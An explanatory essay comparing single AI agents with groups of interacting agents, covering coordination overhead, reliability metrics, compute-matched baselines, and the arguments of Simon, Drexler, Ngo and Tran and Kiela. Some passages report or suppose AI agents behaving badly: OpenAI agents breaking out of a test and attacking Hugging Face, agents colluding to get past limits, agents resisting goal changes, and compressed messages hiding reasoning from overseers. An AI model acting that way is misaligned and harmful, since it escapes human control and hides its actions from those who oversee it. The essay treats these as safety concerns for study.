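# One artificial mind or many: what a group of interacting AI agents offers that a single one does not

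## What is being compared

A single-agent AI system carries out a whole task in one process. A multi-agent system divides the task among several processes, each with a partial view of it, which pass messages or work on the same files. Companies now run both. Developers who use Cursor, an AI code editor, can set many agents to work in parallel on one program, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. In September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents under their direction had settled a famous open problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported. The question of which design is more reliable is much older and still open.

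### Agents, contexts and models

A model is a trained network: a very large set of numbers, fixed once training ends, that takes in text and produces a continuation. A program turns a model into an agent by running it in a loop and giving it tools, such as a web search or a code editor. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) uses nearly the same definition. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists an agent's parts as a model that does the reasoning, a set of tool calls it can make, a memory, and a rule that determines the next action from the history of actions and results. After each step, the program adds the latest action and its result to the history, and the model reads the history again.

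That history and the instructions make up the agent's context. The context has a size limit, counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic's research system saves its plan outside the context because the software cuts the context short once it passes 200,000 tokens.

A model does not change while it runs, so any number of agents can use the same one at once. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) formalizes this for a group whose members share every parameter and differ only through sampling, the random draw by which a model picks its next token. OpenAI's 10,000 agents all ran on one unreleased model, and they continued when OpenAI moved them to a further trained version partway through the work. "Ten thousand agents" is therefore a count of contexts, not of different ways of thinking, and there may have been very few of those.

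An agent that rereads and corrects its own draft is still one agent. Kim and colleagues define a single-agent system as one with a single "reasoning locus", meaning one sequential loop controlled by one running model, whatever tools or self-review it uses. The difference between one agent and two can be small. A system has one agent if the model checks its draft in the context where it wrote it, but two if a fresh context receives the draft and checks it, even with the same model and instructions.

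### Five arrangements and one contract

Kim and colleagues compared five arrangements that cover the common patterns in current systems. A made-up task shows how they differ. A buyer wants to know whether a sixty-page supply contract exposes it to large losses. Clause 14 caps the buyer's liability at one year's fees, but a definition on page 3 excludes data breaches from the cap.

A **single** agent reads all sixty pages in one context. It has both passages available when it writes about clause 14, though it may make poor use of something it read fifty pages earlier.

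In the **independent** arrangement, three agents review the contract without communicating, and an aggregator joins their reports. In Kim and colleagues' version, the aggregator neither compares the reports nor takes a vote, so if one agent writes that the cap holds and another that it does not, the buyer gets both statements.

The **centralised** arrangement adds an orchestrator, which gives the definitions to one agent, liability to another and termination to a third. The agents report only to the orchestrator. The agent on clause 14 never saw page 3, so it will probably report that the cap is sound. The orchestrator has to notice that the report on definitions affects the report on liability, and can then order a second round. In Anthropic's research product, for example, a lead agent starts three to five subagents, waits for all of them to finish, and decides whether to start more.

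Nobody is in charge in the **decentralised** arrangement. Each agent drafts a view, then reads all the others' views and revises its own over several rounds. If one agent spots the exception for data breaches, the whole group sees it, but a confident mistake reaches the group just as fast.

The **hybrid** keeps the orchestrator but allows some direct messages between agents, so the agent working on clause 14 can ask the agent working on definitions what "losses" covers.

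| Arrangement | Permitted messages | Model calls, roughly | Overhead measured by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | none | k | 0% |
| Independent | each agent to the aggregator | nk | 58% |
| Centralised | orchestrator to and from each agent | rnk | 285% |
| Decentralised | every agent to every other | dnk | 263% |
| Hybrid | orchestrator's channels plus some between peers | rnk, plus peer rounds | 515% |

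Here k is the maximum number of steps per agent, n the number of agents, r the number of orchestrator rounds and d the number of debate rounds. Overhead is the extra coordination work relative to a single agent. A centralised group of three agents, with ten steps each and two orchestrator rounds, makes about sixty model calls, compared with ten for a single agent.

### Dividing, competing, checking

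Agents message each other for different purposes, which a map of who may message whom doesn't show. Agents that **divide** a task each do a different part, as with the three sections of the contract. Agents that **compete** produce rival answers to the same question. For example, two agents each write a full review and a judge picks the better one. Competing agents can also have different goals, as when the buyer's agent and the seller's agent negotiate clause 14. An agent that **checks** looks for faults in another agent's finished work.

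Real systems mix these relations. Cursor's planner agents break a goal into smaller tasks and its worker agents carry them out, which is division. Cursor then tried several reviewers on the same work: one saw the worker's full transcript, one only the output, and one only the codebase. The Decoder reports that no single reviewer caught everything and that the combination was more reliable. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tests a design that contains all three relations: two "solvers" answer the question separately, a "fact extractor" collects the facts they need, and a "skeptic" looks for pitfalls. When such a group does better or worse than one agent, we cannot tell from the total score which relation was responsible, and this makes much of the published evidence harder to interpret.

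### Four meanings of reliability

"Reliable" also needs a definition. Four quantities matter when comparing one agent with a group, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

The **success rate** is the share of tasks the system gets right. Most benchmarks report only this.

The **spread of outcomes** is how much a system's results vary when it repeats the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)² from the success rate p on that task, and averaging over tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the system succeeds half the time. Suppose two systems are each right 80% of the time. One always solves the same four tasks in five and never solves the other, so its consistency is 1. The second has an 80% chance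 of solving every task, so its consistency is only 0.36. A user can learn which tasks to trust the first system with, but not the second, because it is equally likely to fail on any task.

**Tolerance of a faulty part** is accuracy with something broken divided by accuracy with everything working, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues break the tools by making them time out or return errors. A member of a group can also be faulty, and the same ratio applies if an experimenter replaces one with an agent that gives wrong answers.

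**Staying within set limits** is the share of runs in which the system breaks none of the rules it was given, such as a ban on deleting records. Rabanser and colleagues score the severity of violations separately and sensibly keep both figures out of their overall average, because a system that does catastrophic harm in one run out of a hundred would still average 99% safe. For a group, the count also has to include violations that members commit jointly.

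Rabanser and colleagues also measure predictability, meaning whether a system's stated confidence matches its results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. A skilled system does not automatically have any of these properties. Across the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

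### The baseline to beat

Anthropic found that a group of agents, with one of its models leading and a smaller one doing the searches, beat a single agent running the larger model by 90.2% on an internal research test. In the same post, it reports that its agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The group therefore probably used about four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The comparison can't show how much of the 90.2% came from having several agents and how much came from using more tokens.

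A fair test gives a single model the same budget as the group. The simplest way to use a bigger budget is to run the model several times and take the most common answer, which is called self-consistency. This can improve accuracy a great deal even though the runs don't communicate, so a group has to beat it to show that communication helps. Suppose the contract question has a yes-or-no answer and one attempt is right 80% of the time. A majority of five independent attempts is right 94% of the time. On a question where one attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time, because voting makes the model's more likely answer even more likely.

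Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, writes the point as an identity:

group − single attempt = (group − best silent use of the same budget) + (best silent use − single attempt)

"Silent" means that no agent reads another's output. Only the first bracket measures coordination; the second measures the gain from extra computation alone. The two can differ widely, as in figures from *Debate or Vote* (2025) that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averages over 14 pairings of model and benchmark. A single run scored 67.0%, a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, and a plain vote over the five agents' opening answers, before any agent had read another's, scored 74.7%. The debate used more computation than the vote but scored about three points lower.

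The same audit covers nine published studies. In 123 comparisons where a group beat a single attempt and the study also reported repeated sampling, 53 of the wins disappeared against the sampled baseline. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so 53 in 123 is not a rate for the whole literature, and most of the 53 wins over a single attempt were already small enough to be noise. The other 70 wins do not prove that coordination helped, because the sampled baseline often used fewer tokens than the group. Crediting a group with a gain requires a sampled baseline that used at least as many tokens as the group, while a baseline that used no more than the group is enough to rule a gain out.

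Whether a single agent gets "at least as much" as a team depends on which resource is counted. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six, including reasoning tokens, total tokens, money and time, and no experiment can equalise all of them. Tran and Kiela match the tokens a system uses for intermediate reasoning. Kim and colleagues match the maximum number of steps by allowing each team member fewer than the single agent. *MADIAVE* (2025), on inferring product attributes that a listing leaves unstated, matches model calls, comparing ten runs of one agent with two agents debating for five rounds. Debate scored 87.9%, against 86.7% for a vote among the ten runs and 85.7% for a single run. But matching calls tends to favour debate, because a debating agent also reads what the others wrote and so uses more tokens per call. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five agents debating for three rounds made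 15 calls but used as many tokens as about 22 separate attempts.

Some groups of agents outperform a single agent given the same amount of computation. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared four methods at matched compute and found that the multi-agent ones were more efficient once tuned. The best results came from a design in which some agents draft answers and others merge them. Communication is most likely to help when agents have different information, when they can use an outside test to tell good corrections from bad ones, or when they run on different models that make different mistakes.

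The Navier-Stokes result has no such baseline. In Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000. He said the company had not run that experiment because of the cost. He gave the group less than 10% of the credit for the result and the underlying model the rest.

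### From the society of mind to the swarm

The question is older than today's AI agents. In the early 1970s Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, began developing a theory with his colleague Seymour Papert, which he published in 1986 as *The Society of Mind*. The theory describes a mind as made up of many simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. Around the same time, a field called distributed artificial intelligence took up the engineering question of how separate programs could solve a problem together. One of its standard devices was the blackboard, a shared store where specialised programs posted partial results for others to use. Such systems relied on messages in a structured format, so designers had to decide in advance what information the programs could exchange.

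Language models loosened that constraint because their agents can write to each other in ordinary sentences. Designers still fixed the roles and hierarchy in most early groups, and, according to Brown, models trained to reason alone handled interruptions from other agents badly. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them, and these groups organize themselves to suit the task. Understanding AI describes the agents in them as mostly clones. The public first saw what such groups could do in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which had sorted themselves into teams without prompting, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

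There are four competing views of groups of AI agents. Some people think that agents with small, well-defined jobs get more right together, and catch more errors, than one agent doing the whole task. Others think that a single agent that sees everything should do at least as well with the same amount of computation, because every handover between agents loses information. Tran and Kiela argue this mathematically. A third group worries that agents that are harmless individually may coordinate to get past limits that would have stopped any one of them, a danger that the safety researcher David Krueger describes in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*. A fourth group objects to counting each agent as a separate mind, since a thousand copies of one model in constant contact may be closer to one mind than to a thousand. Krueger similarly says that a bee colony "may even be better viewed as having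 one single mind".

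## The case for a group of limited minds

Supporters of this view want a capable system in which no single part has to be very capable or very trustworthy. The claim about capability goes back to Minsky, who described in *The Society of Mind* how a child builds a tower of blocks. One agent finds a block, another grasps it, and another puts it on the pile, but none of them knows what a tower is. Minsky thought that intelligence came from many different kinds of process working together, each with its own way of representing the world, and that nobody would find a single principle behind it.

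This is encouraging for engineers because it suggests that modest parts can combine into something far more capable than any of them. But Minsky was describing the inside of one mind, and a single AI agent may have many such parts inside its network. A case for groups therefore needs a reason to make the parts separate agents that people can inspect and replace.

### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found AI research, gave a reason to build things in parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each and whose phones keep ringing. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone,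 he loses only his work on the unit in his hands.

Suppose a watchmaker has a 1% chance of getting a call each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes a 1,000-part watch without a call with probability 0.99^1000, or about 4 times in 100,000 attempts. Hora needs 111 ten-part assemblies per watch, and he finishes each one without a call with probability 0.99^10, or about 90% of the time.

Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. The true figure is about half that, as Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, explained to students at MIT. Simon had used the work lost per interruption where he needed the work lost per assembly. If p is the chance of a call, adding one part takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and after each failed try the watchmaker must rebuild everything that came before. The expected number of steps to finish an assembly of k parts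 is therefore

S(k) = [1/(1 − p)^k − 1] / p

This grows exponentially with k, and Hora does well because he keeps k at ten. His advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. The top row of this table has Saltzer's figures, and the other two rows come from the same formula.

| Chance of a call per part | Tempus, steps per watch | Hora, steps per watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |
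| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 |

With one call per 10,000 parts, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora has to join his units together as well as build them. If a call stands for an error that ruins the work in progress, dividing a task saves a lot of time when agents err often, but takes more time than it saves when they rarely do. Better models make fewer errors, which weakens the argument for dividing tasks unless people respond by giving them longer ones.

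### What makes a part separable

Hora's units stay together when he puts them down, and he can be sure that each one is right. Another of Simon's examples shows how much it matters that each part can be checked separately. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he needs only about 500. Without the clicks, giving each dial to a different burglar would be useless, because none of them could tell when his dial was right. In programming, an automated test can serve as the click, but most paragraphs of a legal opinion have no such test.

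The parts must also affect one another only weakly. Simon called such a system "nearly decomposable" and illustrated it with a building whose outer walls let no heat through, whose rooms are well insulated from one another, and whose cubicles within each room are separated by poorly insulating partitions. After a few hours the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Each room behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a long one it responds only to the average temperature of the others. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to describe the building. If a task has this structure, an orchestrator can manage it with a short summary from each agent.

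The supply contract from the previous section doesn't have this structure. A definition on page 3 changes what clause 14 means, and a summary of each section could easily leave out that link. Simon acknowledged that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. He thought they were common in nature because complex things have time to evolve only if they form from stable parts. But the tasks people give AI systems haven't been through this selection, and their parts may depend heavily on one another. Saltzer adds that the right way to divide a system can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

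Hora also works alone, so his success is a good argument for working in stable stages but not for using several agents. A single agent can work in stages by saving each finished piece outside its context. The case for using several agents has to rest on a benefit that stages alone can't provide.

### Services instead of an agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based his case mainly on control. He said in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that Minsky had chaired his doctoral committee. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish the idea that checks and balances among several untrustworthy AI systems could produce trustworthy answers.

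Drexler's technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues against a picture then common in writing on AI safety, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives as a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Drexler thought that people could have everything such an agent offers without building one. His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), give the argument as a chain of questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, or services. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it. Once AI systems can develop a new service for any task people bring to them, the systems together are as general as an AGI, although no single one of them has to be.

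No service needs every skill. A translation service doesn't have to design spacecraft, and if it lacks an ability it needs, a separate development service can build a better version. The translation service can therefore stay fixed while people use it, whereas AGI is pictured as one agent that both provides the service and rewrites itself.

Drexler gives engineering design as an example. One system talks with the customer about what to build, and another turns the conversation into a technical specification. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. A shared library stores designs that may be useful again, and further systems compare and screen the results before anyone builds anything. Human engineers organise design in much the same way. An AGI would have to do all of this work too, but the steps would be hidden.

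None of these components has the task of pursuing a goal in the wider world. Each works within limits of time and resources, and developers keep the versions that do their task well while using little of either. Drexler concludes that components optimised in this way will have no spare time to think about world domination.

That conclusion is too hasty, because selecting for low cost removes waste but leaves abilities that cost nothing extra to keep. Modern language models have many such abilities. One network can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers often give it a narrow job because that is easier than training a specialist from scratch. In 2019 Drexler expected an AGI agent to require conceptual breakthroughs, while services would grow out of ordinary development. He has since accepted that language models weaken this argument considerably, though he doesn't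 think they defeat it.

### An agency instead of an agent

In Drexler's later proposal, the open agency model, the same very capable AI model could fill every role. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Each copy is instead limited in what it knows, how long it works and what it is allowed to do.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* sets out four jobs: proposing plans, choosing between them, carrying them out and overseeing the results. Suppose the buyer wants to renegotiate clause 14. Several models compete to draft a new clause and to criticise one another's drafts. The buyer's lawyer chooses a draft, with advice from AI systems that compete to point out problems. One agent sends the chosen text to the supplier and another updates the insurance paperwork, each with its own budget and deadline. Separate systems check the work against the plan as it happens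 and report to the lawyer, who can change the plan.

Only a separate agent can send the clause that the models draft, and that agent can't influence what the clause says. When an agent finishes its task, it has no goal left to pursue. The long-term aim exists only in the plan, which people can read and rewrite. Drexler thinks this makes the system easier to correct. An agent with a lasting goal may resist attempts to change that goal, whereas a planning model receives its goal in a prompt, and the next prompt can contain a different one.

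However, a group can keep a goal even if none of its members does. A company may pursue market share for decades while its entire staff turns over, because the goal is built into its budgets, bonuses and standing instructions. Files and automatic prompts could similarly preserve a goal in a group of short-lived agents. Drexler recognised in 2019 that linked services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he called for more research on how to avoid this.

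The model also relies on people making real choices. Drexler warned that if AI companies compete for customers, they will tend to produce advice that is appealing even when it is harmful. The lawyer might then approve whichever draft has the most attractive argument. The model also requires that the critics not side with the drafters, which Drexler believes designers can ensure.

### A group of equals

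In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagined a group closer to today's swarms, whose members are each generally intelligent and can swap roles. They may begin as copies of one agent, and they may have ambitious goals of their own. They cooperate because it suits each of them, whereas a designer trains the modules of a single AGI together on one objective. Ngo asked how such a collective would compare with a single AGI capable of the same amount of intellectual work.

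The collective might be easier to understand than a single mind, because its members have to pass information in a common language, while modules inside one network can develop specialised ways of communicating. It would also be more flexible, because it could redesign its own rules as people change the rules of a meeting, which they find much easier than changing how a brain works.

Ngo concedes that parts fit together better when a designer trains them together. For this reason, he expects that one person with a double-sized brain would far outthink a pair of ordinary people working together. The members of a group also need not communicate through anything as slow as language, since designers could let them exchange data at any speed.

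Retraining could be harder too, because when the group fails it may not be clear which member to correct. Ngo describes a case in which one agent starts to learn a useful skill and gets in the others' way. The group's reward falls, so the agent learns to stop trying.

Ngo was unsure how being a group would affect its goals. Members with different goals might make the group less single-minded. But competition between them could also make it more dangerous, as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. He thought that if developers used the same training methods for both designs, it would be much less clear which one to prefer. His essay therefore supports groups on a few particular points, but not overall.

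### What would count against each advantage

Supporters claim five advantages for groups, besides the hope that several agents won't all make the same mistake. Any one of the five could be false even if the others are true.

An agent with one job needs less in its context, and developers can train and test it for that job alone. Drexler saw no compelling reason to train one undifferentiated system on everything from conversation to driving, given how badly skills transferred even between similar games. This claim about specialisation would fail if one general agent did the same jobs equally well, in turn and on the same budget. Experimenters can also test this by swapping the roles. If the agent instructed to review liability reviews definitions just as well as the agent instructed to review them, the instructions made no difference.

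Parallel work mainly saves time. It makes a group more accurate only if the group uses the saved time for more attempts or more checks. If 40 of a task's 100 steps must happen one after another, even a thousand agents can't finish it in less time than those 40 steps take. A group has no speed advantage on tasks where working in parallel and then combining the results takes as long as using a single agent.

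A developer can replace one agent in a group as an engineer replaces a standard part. If the agent that reads definitions performs badly, the developer can test it separately and swap in a better one without changing the rest. This works only if improving one agent reliably improves the group. Evidence against that would be repeated upgrades in which the new agents did better than the old ones when tested alone but the group did worse, perhaps because the other agents relied on how the old ones behaved.

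Readable messages give people a record of what the agents told one another. Ngo suggested that limiting how much the agents can send might make this record easier to interpret. Donald Hobson replied in a comment on Ngo's essay that agents under a tight limit would compress their messages, and that perfectly compressed data looks like noise to anyone who can't decompress it. Even messages in plain English might leave out the real reasons for a decision. Researchers can test this by editing a message and checking whether the receiving agent changes its behaviour to match. If it usually doesn't, people can't rely on the messages to explain what the group does.

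The last advantage, limited permissions, is the hardest for a single agent to match. A program can withhold access to email until the final step, but by then the agent's context may contain everything it has read, including confidential files and any text that someone planted to mislead it. With separate agents, a designer can pass only the approved draft to the agent that sends email. This separation would offer little protection if groups produced forbidden results about as often as one agent with every permission, for example because their members asked one another to do what they weren't permitted to do themselves.

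### Competition from unified agents

Even if a group of bounded services were safer, companies and armies might still choose a unified agent. It loses no information in handovers and doesn't wait for a person to choose a plan, so whoever gave it control might outpace a more cautious rival.

Drexler accepts this for decisions where speed is critical, such as those in missile defence and high-frequency trading. He thinks strategy is different because the stakes are higher and quality matters more than speed. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one from a list in moments. People can also approve a fast response in advance. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over years and decades, but that strategy allows an immediate counterstrike. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their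 authority, because giving up more and more of it would bring increasing risks for shrinking benefits.

He also replies on economic grounds that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that if services can do all of this, there is little practical reason to build a riskier agent.

Drexler's argument is convincing about nuclear strategy but much less so about everyday work. A company that wants a month of programming done can use a chain of bounded agents with a person approving each plan, or it can let one agent do the job without waiting for approval. Almost all the decisions are small, and each wait costs money. Some customers will also want an agent told to make as much money as possible, with no end date, which is exactly what a bounded service is designed not to be. Drexler argued only that people could do without such agents. He described money-maximisers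 as a particularly difficult problem, and he thought that people would probably build AGI "unless actively prevented" and that advanced services would make this easier.

Since then, developers have built groups of agents more readily than they have limited the agents in them. OpenAI's self-organising groups of clones, for example, resemble Ngo's collective much more than Drexler's agency, so their successes are weak evidence of how well a group with strictly separated roles would perform.

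## The case for one mind that sees the whole task

People who favour a single agent point first to the information lost in handovers. When one agent reads a file and reports to another, the report is nearly always shorter than the file, and the receiver can use only what the sender included. An agent with the whole task in its own context avoids this loss.

### What a handover can lose

The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, makes this argument exact. It uses mutual information, I(X;Y), which measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. A yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty, so a document that settles the question provides one bit. Suppose that X leads to Y, that Y leads to Z, and that Z has no other connection with X. Then

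I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Turning Y into Z can't add information about X. Z has as much information about X as Y does only if it keeps everything in Y that bears on X.

Let X be the answer to whether the cap on the buyer's liability covers data breaches, Y the supply contract, and Z one agent's summary of it. The contract settles the question, so it provides one bit about X. Page 3 contains an exception for data breaches, but the agent writes only that clause 14 caps liability at one year's fees. It would have written the same sentence without the exception, so the summary provides zero bits about X. Another agent that has only the summary can't work out the answer, however long it reasons, and it probably won't ask because nothing in the summary looks wrong. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that standard agent designs have no step for checking that a message kept its meaning.

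An agent's message can be accurate and still omit the information another agent needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe two agents, one of which knows what type of connector a customer ordered and the other what type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can correctly report a 50% chance of a match, but the two reports together don't show whether the types match. Chu and Shen tested three language models on orders that also specified capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. Two of the three models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so their errors came entirely from sending probabilities instead of specifications.

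A sender often can't know which fact the receiver will need. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent held a table of yes-or-no service decisions and the other held the error code to look up. When the first agent didn't know the code and had only 64 tokens to describe the table, the pair got 74 of 100 cases right. When it received the code first, they got all 100. Chu and Shen also tried a compact encoding that fitted the whole table into the message, on 50 cases, and the pair got all 50 right. A handover therefore doesn't have to lose anything important if the receiver can first ask for what it needs or the message has room for everything.

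### A proof and a test

Tran and Kiela apply the inequality to AI agents. Let Y now be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that members of a group pass on. The group produces M from C, so I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M). The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from M, because an agent with C could write the messages itself and then do whatever their receiver would have done. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar theorem that a central decision maker does at least as well as any network of agents that delegate decisions, provided it sees the same evidence.

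The proof assumes an ideal reader who extracts everything a text reveals. To test whether the result holds for real models, Tran and Kiela used questions from FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue. Both sets require several facts in sequence, such as who designed a bridge and then where that person was born. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They limited each system's thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The single agent could use the whole allowance in one call, while the members of a group had to share it.

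They tested five kinds of group. In the chain, a planner splits the question into steps, workers carry them out in turn, and an aggregator writes the answer. In the parallel version, the workers take separate subtasks at the same time. The role-based group has two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. In the debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge chooses one of the answers. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the four models and two question sets.

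| Ceiling on thinking tokens | Single | Chain | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, no system had room for useful reasoning. With 1,000, the single agent scored three points higher than the best group. With 10,000, the three groups in which some agents try to answer the whole question had almost caught up. The two designs that split the question into pieces were still 3.9 and 2.7 points behind, as one would expect if handovers between agents cause the gap.

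The groups that caught up with the single agent also used more tokens, because Tran and Kiela set a token ceiling but didn't make every system reach it. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a 10,000-token ceiling, the single agent scored 26.3% using about 1,300 tokens, while a role-based group scored 27.1% using about 4,850. Debate clearly beat the single agent in one case, scoring 47.0% against 41.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a 5,000-token ceiling. Prompting the single agent to start by considering several interpretations raised its score to 45.5%.

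Tran and Kiela also read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right and the chain wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse was true on 72. In 23 of the 124, less than a fifth, the chain had found the right answer but failed to give it. In the rest it never wrote the right answer down, and it tended to drift from the question and consider too many candidates. The test was mild, though, because every worker in the chain saw the original question and the results of earlier steps, whereas the agent on clause 14 never sees page 3.

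### When groups catch up

Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up if they use more computation, or if a single agent makes poor use of a long context. To imitate poor use of context, they damaged the reasoning Qwen3 wrote before answering. With 30% of the text masked or replaced by random tokens, the single agent stayed ahead of the chain, but at 70% the chain did better. Deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences didn't produce a clear reversal.

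Random damage is a crude stand-in for a context that has simply grown long. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate how long a task must be before handovers pay for themselves. Suppose each step adds k tokens to the context, and each token raises the chance of failure at a step by about λ. Suppose also that a fresh agent takes over after every step with a note of s tokens, and that relying on the note adds about h to the chance of failure. The chain of fresh agents then beats a single agent if the number of steps L satisfies

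L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

For example, if k is 400, s is 300, λ is 5 in a million and h is 2%, the chain does better on tasks of 22 steps or more. If a longer context does no harm, λ is zero and the single agent does at least as well on tasks of any length, as Tran and Kiela conclude.

Anchan and Sen then had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, keep the running balance of a ledger. Some transactions identified their amount only by the number of an earlier transaction, up to twelve steps back. The single agent worked through the whole ledger in one context. In the chain, a new agent took over every five transactions, with a note of the balance, the sums on hold and the last twelve transactions. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when its context was under 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. On ledgers of 20 transactions, the single agent got the final balance right 49% of the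 time and the chain 64%. At 50 transactions the figures were 4% and 18%, and at 100 they were 0% and 10%.

This is good evidence that a long context can do more harm than a handover, at least for a small model. But Anchan and Sen knew in advance what the notes had to contain, whereas nobody can list beforehand which of a contract's sixty pages will matter to clause 14. A single agent working in stages, like Hora, could also get this benefit by clearing its context after each stage. Models that handle long contexts better will make the single agent the better choice for longer tasks.

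The inequality also stops applying if the receiver has another way to get the facts. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, imagine a service centre that can handle eleven of its twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the twelfth. A specialist can report, with a single yes or no, either whether a particular provider is free or whether any provider is. A yes about a particular provider completes the plan at once, while a yes about any provider tells the coordinator which record to open for a name. A coordinator that can reopen the records can recover what a report left out, though it has to read more. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) similarly argues that rounds of debate alone can't add information about the evidence, but another look at the evidence can.

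A group may also reach information that a single agent can't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mentions tasks that need separate contexts, tools running in parallel or isolated environments. If a group does better because it read more, the result doesn't show that coordination helps. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, think most published comparisons confuse the effect of coordination with the effect of having more information.

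### Decisions that nobody wrote down

Agents can produce work that doesn't fit together even if no information is lost in the messages between them. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes two agents building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent builds the background and the other the bird. The first misunderstands its task and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Giving both agents the full history of the task might prevent that mistake, but the bird and the background could still come out in different visual styles, because neither agent can see what the other is doing.

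Yan, who works at Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, states the principle this way: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." Suppose one agent rewrites the contract's definitions while another rewrites clause 14. One takes "fees" to mean the fees the buyer has paid, and the other takes it to mean all fees due. Each draft is sensible, but together they leave the size of the cap in doubt. Nobody had decided what "fees" meant when the work was divided, so there was no decision for a summary to leave out. A single agent working in sequence would see its own earlier choice before making the next one.

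In 2025, Yan therefore recommended using a single agent by default. For tasks too long for one context, he suggested using a separate model to compress the history into key details and decisions, though he admitted that this is hard to get right. His recommendation is a practitioner's judgement, as his essay gives no figures on how often parallel agents clash.

Yan (2026) narrowed his advice ten months later in *Multi-Agents*. He still objects to several agents writing code in parallel, but reports that extra agents help when they contribute ideas or criticism and only one agent makes the changes. By then, groups of agents had built a web browser and a compiler. Yan replies that such projects have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. Without such a test, conflicting decisions can go unnoticed.

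Cognition has since started letting a manager agent divide larger tasks among several Devins. This took more work than the company expected. The managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little information on, and agents wrongly assumed that others had the same information they did. These problems may shrink as developers train models to work together, but they are the ones we would expect from Yan's original argument.

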